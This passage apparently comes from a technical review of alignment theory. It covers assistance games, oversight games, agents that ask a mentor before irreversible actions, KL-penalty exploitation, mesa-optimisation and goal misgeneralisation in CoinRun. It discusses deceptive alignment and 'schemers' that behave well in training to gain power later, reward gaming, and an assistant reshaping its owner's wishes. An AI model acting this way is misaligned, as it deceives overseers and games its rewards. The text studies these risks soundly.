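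The players learn faster if they agree beforehand on sequences of actions that signal the assistant to change its policy. With such an agreement, regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. Without one, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds with the agreement and 10,000 times as many without it.

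Both bounds also depend on the number of actions. With four actions each and the unstated constants set to 1, the slower bound gives no useful guarantee until after more than 200 billion rounds, and the faster one gives none until after more than 80 million. Real learners may do far better than a worst-case bound, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. For now, the result describes eventual performance and gives an owner no useful guarantee about her first 1,000 evenings.

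### What the learning theorem assumes

The assistant sees the reward at the end of every round, so it doesn't have to infer what the person values from ambiguous behaviour, and the problem becomes one of communication. If the household assistant takes the button press as its reward, the theorem guarantees a good number of button presses. It assumes that the presses track how orderly the house is, which was the original question.

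The person also follows a prescribed algorithm. In each round she feeds all her past preferences into a program that computes a scheme for both players, and then plays her half. The program changes schemes rarely, which gives the assistant time to adjust by learning from its rewards. This is clever because the assistant needs to know only its own actions and their rewards. But the person would have to do the calculations herself or own a device that knows her preferences and does them for her, and she could connect such a device to the assistant.

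The theorem assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so preferences may change from round to round but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that something like this assumption is necessary. With three possible wishes and two cards, an opponent who chooses each wish after studying the players' habits can limit their success rate to one half, while some fixed scheme would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. The gap remains at least one sixth of all rounds, however long they play. The weaker guarantee, 63% of the best fixed scheme's success rate, also fails with five wishes and four cards. The best scheme then succeeds at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is slightly more than the one half to which the opponent can limit the players.

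An owner doesn't try to be misunderstood, and her wishes might depend on the assistant in ways that make its job easier. The proof shows that a guarantee has to assume something about how her wishes depend on it. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that can change what its owner wants, for example by persuading her that a clear floor is enough.

Rounds are also separate, so damage the assistant does in one round does not carry over to the next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case where one preference lasts through a long interaction, as with the owner who wants an orderly home.

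### Choosing when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) starts with a machine that has already been trained, perhaps badly, and adds a layer that decides when the machine should consult a person. At each step the trained policy proposes an action. The layer chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment the person chooses "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati leave out forced intervention to study when a machine has a reason to accept oversight.

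Their main theorem says that if the machine gains by switching from ask to play in some state, the person doesn't lose. It needs two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which each player's value splits into a shared part and a part that the player's own policy can't affect. For the machine and the person,

$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

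The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that $U^H$ doesn't fall when the machine stops asking. In the proof, $U^{AI}$ stays the same when the machine switches to play, so any gain must come from the shared part $\Phi$. The person shares that gain, and by the ask-burden assumption she loses nothing elsewhere.

The condition fails for an owner who likes being asked, perhaps because she enjoys the company. If the switch raises $\Phi$ by 1 but deprives her of conversation she values at 3, the assistant gains 1 and she loses 2 overall.

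Designers can meet both conditions by giving the machine and the person the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, because whatever is good for one is by definition good for the other. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions for rewards that are only nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, the person's loss is at most

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

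With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 4, which is 400 times the difference $\kappa$. Small disagreements can therefore add up over a long horizon.

In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the shared reward penalises unsafe actions heavily and asking and overseeing slightly. One test used a grid in which lava had appeared on the routes the trained policy preferred. The overseer could only substitute a random safe move, yet the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players ended up asking and overseeing about 28% of the time. Another test used 144 scenarios in which an AI agent works with tools such as email and payment services. A language model also played the person, so the test shows that two programs can learn to coordinate, and they leave tests with real people to future work. In both tests someone had to specify which actions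 were unsafe, which is a large part of what a value learner is supposed to find out.

The three recent theorems assume different things:

| Theorem | Guarantee | Needed from the person | Needed about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | In the long run, about 63% of what the best fixed scheme earns | She runs the prescribed algorithm | The assistant sees the true reward after each round |
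| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | The best possible play after one signal | She signals as a perfect teacher would | It is on a known list, and each goal has its own free signal |
| Overman and Bayati | The machine can't gain by asking less at the person's expense | She gets no separate benefit from being asked | Both players' incentives share a potential function |

Each theorem solves part of the problem by assuming away another part. Neither of the 2026 theorems covers an owner who signals imperfectly to an assistant that never sees the true reward. The Oversight Game could cover this case, but only if somebody has already aligned the assistant's incentives with the owner's.

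### People whose values form no single utility function

All these games assume that the person has a reward function for the machine to serve. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that people don't have one. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty are often incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for ranking them. If Berlin is right, the function that an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist, because any utility function would rank every outcome. Spizzirri argues that uncertainty about $\theta$ doesn't help, because it covers only which utility function someone has, not whether she has one.

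A single function can't represent some preferences. Suppose the owner has one free wall, where she could keep her late mother's piano or put a workbench for her son, and she finds neither option better. Then a friend offers to tune the piano for free. If the two options had been exactly equal in value, this small improvement would make the piano the better choice. But she may still find neither better, and then no assignment of single numbers to the untuned piano, the tuned piano and the workbench fits her preferences.

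One reply is to use several functions. One might give the piano 10 and the workbench 6, while another gives them 4 and 9. The assistant treats an option as better only if it scores higher on every function. Tuning the piano raises its scores to 11 and 5, but neither option scores higher on both functions, which matches the owner's own conflict. Spizzirri accepts that such methods are a real improvement but says they only postpone the problem. The wall can't stay empty forever, so the assistant must eventually weigh the functions against each other, pick at random or ask her. He objects that weighing brings back the common measure, that picking at random gives up the claim to follow her values, and that asking about every decision doesn't scale.

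This objection is less serious than it sounds for an assistant that is meant to ask anyway. Most tidying decisions don't set loyalty against fairness, so it might rarely need to ask. And if two options are incomparable, picking either may not be a mistake, since people have to do the same. The objection is more serious for a system that makes many such choices for many people, such as Spizzirri's example of a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

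Incomparability also changes the argument for leaving the off switch alone. That argument assumes that the owner's decision reveals whether a plan is good or bad for her. If the plan is to sell the piano, there may be no answer to reveal. Her decision would then settle the question, and an error rate of 10% or 35% would have no meaning. Designers can still build an assistant that defers to her, but they need a different reason, for example that the decision is hers to make.

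Another reply is that people have preferences about how to resolve conflicts among their own values, and a machine could learn those preferences. The owner might want family to come before tidiness, or want to sleep on any decision she can't undo. Spizzirri answers that these higher preferences are values too and may conflict in the same way, so resolving them takes still higher preferences, and the series either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. But even if higher preferences leave some conflicts open, they may settle many others.

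Spizzirri thinks the real danger lies in fixing a description of human values and then optimising for it. The reply he takes most seriously is that the machine can keep updating, and he calls assistance games a genuine structural improvement because they leave room for correction. But their updates only change which $\theta$ the machine considers likely, not the list of possibilities or the assumption that a utility function is the right kind of description. He wants a system that can change its whole way of understanding values through its dealings with people. He admits that he hasn't proved that no fixed description could work, and that whether anyone can build the alternative is an open question. A proof about such a system would also be harder to state, because every theorem about assistance games measures success against a reward function that stays fixed while the machine learns.

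## Learners that can ask a mentor before acting

In the repeated assistance games, damage from one round never carried over to the next, but damage in a house may last. Suppose the piano needs cleaning and the cupboard holds ten unlabelled bottles. Nine contain harmless cleaners, some better than others, and one contains a solvent that would permanently ruin the varnish. An assistant that tries all ten to find the best cleaner is certain to ruin the piano. If it tries only three, it still has a 30% chance of ruining the piano, and it may miss the best cleaner.

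*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that most learning algorithms with guarantees try essentially every behaviour and see what works, which is sensible only if no single mistake is too harmful.

### Why ordinary guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a "trap" if entering it makes the learner lose a fixed share of all its future reward. In her example, one action gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. If a learner takes the first action with probability $p$, its expected loss over $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. These losses add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more, and nothing the learner finds out afterwards can reduce it.

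Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each episode, as when a simulated car crashes and a new one appears. They can also compare the learner only with the best that any policy could still achieve from the learner's current state. By that measure, an assistant that has ruined the piano's varnish has zero regret from then on, because no policy could restore it.

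An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers, it eventually acts as well as it still can. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

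### Kosoy's delegating learner

To avoid traps, a learner needs some knowledge that it didn't get by trial and error. Kosoy's learner gets it from an adviser. At each step it either acts or delegates, and if it delegates, it sees what the adviser does and what happens next. It starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. It then repeats these steps:

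1. Draw a hypothesis at random, according to current beliefs, and adopt its best policy for a fixed stretch of time.
2. Before each action, check it against every hypothesis still in play. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action here, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs after each step, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.
4. If the hypothesis drawn in step 1 drops out, take any action that passes the check until the stretch ends, or delegate if none passes.

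The adviser must be what Kosoy calls "sane", meaning that she never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state she takes a best long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. She needn't be good at the job, since with $\epsilon = 0.01$ she could choose a mediocre action nearly 99% of the time.

In the bottle example, suppose the assistant has ten hypotheses. Under each, a different bottle holds the solvent and the owner uses the other nine equally often. At first no bottle passes the check, so the assistant delegates. The owner uses bottle 3, which rules out the hypothesis that it holds the solvent, so the assistant may now use that bottle itself. If it later wants to try bottle 7, which she hasn't touched, it delegates again. The assistant may never find out which bottle holds the solvent, but it doesn't need to know this to avoid using it.

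Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, against the best possible policy and not just against the adviser. She proves that it is at most a constant times

$$\Big(N^6 \ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ reflects how much a mistake can cost when it isn't fatal. The learner's horizon, the number of steps it effectively cares about, is about $1/(1-\gamma)$. Halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long, over which the number of delegations only about doubles. Doubling the number of hypotheses is expensive, because the horizon must then be about 64 times as long to give the same bound.

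The theorem applies only when there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and one of the hypotheses is true. The "never" in the definition of a sane adviser is also literal. An owner who reaches for the solvent by mistake once in a thousand evenings doesn't meet that definition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her assistant.

### A pessimistic agent

A finite list of hypotheses is unlikely to include an accurate description of a real house. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, which could include every computable one, and again assume that the true model is on the list. Their agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models, and chooses the policy for which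 this is highest.

Suppose the assistant has three models of bottle 7: an excellent cleaner worth 0.9, with probability 0.70; an ordinary cleaner worth 0.8, with probability 0.27; and the solvent, worth 0, with probability 0.03. A dry cloth is worth 0.6 whatever the bottle contains. An agent that maximises expected reward uses the bottle, for an average of about 0.85. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ also uses the bottle, because the two favourable models cover 97% of its belief and the worse of them is worth 0.8. At $\beta = 0.99$ the agent has to include the solvent, so the worst case for the bottle is 0 and it uses the cloth.

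On its own, such an agent would hardly ever discover anything better than the cloth, so it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn if she took over. It defers to her if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. If the mentor's value under the sampled models is 0.8 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent with the cloth defers 10% of the time.

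Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's and the probability that the agent asks her goes to zero. Both results are asymptotic, so the owner can't use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask in the first year.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

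$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is its prior probability relative to that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the evidence can't separate the two. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to keep $\mu_E$ in view, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

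This result is remarkable because nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognise it. For example, the household assistant never pressed the approval button itself in its 1,000 days, and the theorem would cover that event even if the owner had never thought to forbid it. The mentor doesn't have to spot danger either, as long as she avoids causing the event herself.

The agent, however, has to be extremely pessimistic. If $w$ is 0.01 and describing the event takes ten extra bits, so $c_E$ is about 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be about 99.99999%. Each additional ten bits brings the required $\beta$ about 1,000 times closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor make all the choices for a period before the agent takes over could raise $w$ considerably.

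The theorem also applies equally to disasters and welcome novelties, so if nobody has ever cleaned behind the piano, the mentor will probably have to do it first. It covers only cases where the agent itself takes the final step that causes something new, so an assistant could still stack boxes higher and higher until the owner adds the one that brings them down.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

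*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that uses no rewards and only tries to act as a demonstrator would. The learner has a list of possible models of the demonstrator's policy. It considers only the models whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

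For example, one model may predict that the owner puts a toy in the box 70% of the time and on the shelf 30% of the time, while another predicts 50% for each. The assistant then puts the toy in the box with probability 0.5, puts it on the shelf with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If the 70% model is right, the toy ends up on the shelf with probability $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, compared with 0.30 if the owner had done everything. In general, if the true model is among those the learner considers plausible, no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were acting, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

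If $w$ is now the prior probability of the true model of the demonstrator, that model always stays in the group with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The bound on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \leq |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The learner may go on asking forever, but because the sum is finite, its probability of asking has to shrink.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner considered 531,441 models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Restaurant requests came in on three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked on about 4% of the steps where there was something to decide. The theorem guarantees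 far less than this. With the $\alpha$ they used and a uniform prior, it bounds the sum of cubes at about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. With two actions, 1,000 steps, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the formula guarantees a probability below 1% under the imitator only if the probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in $10^{1{,}600{,}000}$. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do.

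### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A household robot will probably never see exactly the same room twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee that covers infinitely many states by letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar ones. They assume that if the mentor's action was right in one state, using it in a similar state does little harm, with the possible harm growing at most in proportion to the distance between the states. Before acting, the agent looks for a sufficiently similar state in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering, and it asks the mentor for help if it finds none.

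Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and lives through her own sequence of events, so an agent that falls into a trap pays for every step afterwards. Over $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both therefore become a vanishing share of the total, but slowly. With the unstated constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the bound on questions falls to one step in ten after 10,000 steps if $n$ is 1, and after $10^{22}$ steps if $n$ is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably.

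The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. To a camera, a bottle of solvent may look almost the same as a bottle of cleaner. The assumption about similar states would then fail, and the assistant would not ask its mentor.

### Matching a mentor and sharing her values

An assistant can do at least as well as its mentor without wanting what she wants. Whether this matters depends on how the theorem measures performance. The pessimistic agent matches its mentor in observed reward. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the higher-reward action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter suggest that people might be glad of this, since the agent has found an improvement. But suppose the mentor tosses a coin to decide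 which of her children picks the music, and she presses the approval button more often when it is her daughter's turn. The assistant would learn to favour the daughter. It would earn more reward than the mentor, but that reward doesn't take into account her reason for tossing the coin.

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorem can't make this mistake because it never sees a reward. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the true reward function, so the bound holds for all reward functions at once, including one that nobody has managed to write down. The agent therefore doesn't need to infer values from behaviour. But the guaranteed performance is no better than the mentor's own, with her bad habits included.

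Caution and access to a mentor are enough for an assistant to avoid the disasters she knows how to avoid. Sharing the owner's values is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An assistant that cares about the piano as much as she does will still ruin it if it tries the ten bottles. The varnish will stay intact if the assistant uses only the bottles she has used, even if it cares nothing for pianos. The assistant needs her values when it has to decide something she couldn't, or when it is supposed to improve on her choices, because then her conduct no longer shows what to do.

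Some researchers doubt that imitation stays as harmless as this suggests. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that people's decisions come from planning, so a flexible model trained to reproduce them will probably develop its own planner. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one about deceptive systems. The imitation theorem partly supports Cohen and Hutter, because it limits the learner's behavior regardless of what happens inside the models. But it applies to a learner that compares many models and asks the mentor when they disagree, and an ordinary network trained on demonstrations does neither.

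### Staying close to a model of human behaviour

Developers have used a less demanding kind of caution with language models. When they train one to earn reward, they penalize it for departing from the original model, which only predicts human text. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes large if the system often does things the predictor gives a very low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail because the predictor is only a model of people.

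Suppose the owner never throws away an unopened letter, but a model of her assigns a 1% probability to her doing so. An assistant that throws away 1% of her unopened letters matches the model exactly and incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the owner is infinite.

Their main theorem shows that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this systematically. For every model of the owner, there is another that behaves identically until some new event, such as the first power cut, and pursues maximum reward from then on, so past behaviour fits both equally well. If the second model takes 20 more bits to describe, an ideal Bayesian predictor has to give it at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that always switches to pursuing reward after a power cut would then incur a penalty of at most about 14 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in total over its lifetime. The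 penalty can prevent this only if the total allowance is smaller than that.

More demonstrations help very little. As the record grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

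The argument relies on a model that fits all the evidence until something new happens, which is nearly the same device used in the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent. The pessimistic agent acts on the worst model it considers plausible, so such a model makes it more cautious. A Bayesian predictor averages over its models, so it assigns some probability to behaviour the owner would never show, and an agent seeking reward can seek out that behaviour.

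Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The trained agent played a teacher, and its reward was another program's rating of how positive a simulated student's replies were. With a total allowance of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored as neutral and was apparently safer than risking a sad reply. The first few silences used much of the allowance, but after them the predictor gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none. With an allowance of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

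The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because silence isn't a catastrophe and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They also didn't confirm one step of the theoretical argument, that the best-rewarded behaviour tends to be simple. But the experiment shows that a trained agent can turn a predictor towards simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, at a low total penalty.

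They propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the cautious imitator from 2021. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the imitator's group of models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to her. When the imitator's models disagree too much, the agent asks for help.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large network. Cohen and colleagues think that training several models and comparing them might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover all the plausible alternatives. The Mixtral experiment tested the failure but not the remedy. Kosoy's learner and the pessimistic agent exist only as mathematics, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical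 use. The largest trial of any of these learners is still the simulated travel agency with three clients. Engineers have built other systems that ask for help, including one for driving, but according to the 2021 paper, all of them were tested in environments that restart.

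## Whether a trained network pursues the goal it was trained on

The pessimistic agent and the machine in an assistance game pursue their objectives by definition. But developers build most modern systems by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights in small steps that improve the network's score. The score depends only on what the network does, so an assistant with the order goal and one with the camera goal would have earned identical scores on all 1,000 evenings.

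### The training objective and the learned goal

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system was shaped to do from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer shaped it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

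Training may produce an optimiser even if nobody intended one, since planning is a good way to score well on many tasks. If it does, there are two objectives. The base objective is the one the training algorithm uses to compare networks, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses to compare its own plans. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the training algorithm found that did well in training.

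Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in a maze where every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The agent would earn the same reward whether its objective was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. They call an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective (the one it was trained on) on past training data but not reliably elsewhere.

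They also divide the designer's task in two. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that matches what the designer wants, and inner alignment means getting the network's own objective to match the base objective. In the household example, the base objective is button presses, but the owner wants order. If the assistant learns to pursue button presses, inner alignment has succeeded but outer alignment has failed. If it learns to pursue order instead, inner alignment has, strictly speaking, failed, yet the assistant does what she wants. Solving both problems would be enough to get the right goal, but a designer with a flawed training signal may have to hope that the network learns a goal other than the one the signal rewards.

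A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the base objective and satisfies it only as a means to some other end. Hubinger and colleagues described how this could happen but could not say how often it would. They wrote that even the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood.

The architectural argument about the assistant moves from a premise about the base objective, that the owner approved only of orderly rooms, to a conclusion about the network's own goal. It needs a further premise connecting the two.

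### How many examples are enough

One candidate is a standard theorem of learning theory. Suppose a learner picks a rule from a finite set $H$, where each rule predicts, say, whether the owner will approve of a given room. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The chance that a particular bad rule gets $m$ independent examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no greater than $\delta$ if

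$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With that many examples, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every rule in $H$ that fits them all will be wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases. It doesn't matter which of these rules the learner picks, or why.

If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a rule, there are $2^{1000}$ rules and $\ln|H|$ is about 693. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, the theorem gives about 69,800 examples, or 191 years at one example per evening. Increasing confidence by reducing $\delta$ to one in a million adds only about 920 examples, but increasing accuracy by reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 multiplies the number by ten.

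For neural networks, the bound requires far too many examples to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit weights could express up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ rules, so the bound would require about 1.1 trillion examples. Networks often do well on new cases after training on far fewer, so training must favour good rules over bad ones in some way that the size of $H$ doesn't reflect.

Even if the owner could collect 69,800 evenings of examples, the guarantee would be weaker than she needs. It covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't apply once the arm is longer. The theorem also gives every error the same weight. An assistant that is wrong on 1% of evenings makes three or four mistakes a year, which is fine if a mistake means a sock on the floor. But if one mistake in a hundred ruins the piano, she can expect a ruined piano about every 27 years. Reducing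 the error rate to one in a million would take about 700 million examples.

The theorem also doesn't cover goals, because the rules in $H$ describe behaviour. Infinitely many evenings like the first 1,000 would satisfy the bound for any $\varepsilon$ but still not distinguish between the order, camera and button goals.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments in which a trained agent competently pursued the wrong goal. The experiments used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. A program generates endless new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand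 end of the level.

The agent learned to finish new levels reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings does nothing sensible.

To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function, the other as a device following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories,

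$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid where both sides of the comparison could be calculated, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point was moved, the probability was about 7%. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

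The agent collects many coins by accident because some lie on its route. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. This agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the paper suggests that the difference may arise only because it avoided monsters and lava better. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

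Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned, moving right or reaching the wall at the end of the level. In some levels they let the agent pass through that wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies, so anyone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

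In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It acted as if keys were valuable in themselves, because collecting them had usually led to reward in training.

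In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, because the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it might appear was quite large.

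These results suggest that 20 carefully chosen evenings out of the household owner's 1,000 might help a lot, provided she knows which proxies to separate from the intended goal. The researchers knew which proxy to separate because they had built the coincidence into the game.

An agent might instead ask for help when the coin moves. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun and found that asking for help consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case it could not notice that the coin had moved. The mentor theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the true model is on the learner's list, or that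 the learner has a perfect measure of similarity.

The CoinRun experiment shows that an architectural argument fails if it concludes that a system pursues its training goal only because the reward was correct and the system did well in varied training. The experiment doesn't show how often larger systems fail in this way. Langosco and colleagues say that their agents don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so the experiment is not evidence that such agents plan in pursuit of an inner objective, let alone conceal one.

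### Does counting goals show that most training fails?

If several goals fit the training data, one can try to count them and estimate what share the designer would accept. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this kind of argument for "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An assistant that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal, such as making paperclips or computing digits of pi, would give an assistant a reason to please its owner for now. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so we should expect training to find a schemer. The argument assumes that the system pursues goals, understands its situation and would do nearly as well in training by scheming as by being sincere.

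Carlsmith thought that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rested on some version of this argument. He put more trust in a "hazy" version, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with one. He admitted this version was "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. A network trained to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples can generalise to new sums, even though most rules that fit those examples do not. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ rules fit all the examples perfectly. A rule picked at random from these would get only about one new sum in 20,000 right, so by the logic of counting, training should produce a network that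 has only memorised its examples. The sample bound does not explain the network's success either, since for a set containing every possible rule it would require about 99 billion examples, nearly a thousand times the number of problems.

Networks can express the bad rules. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

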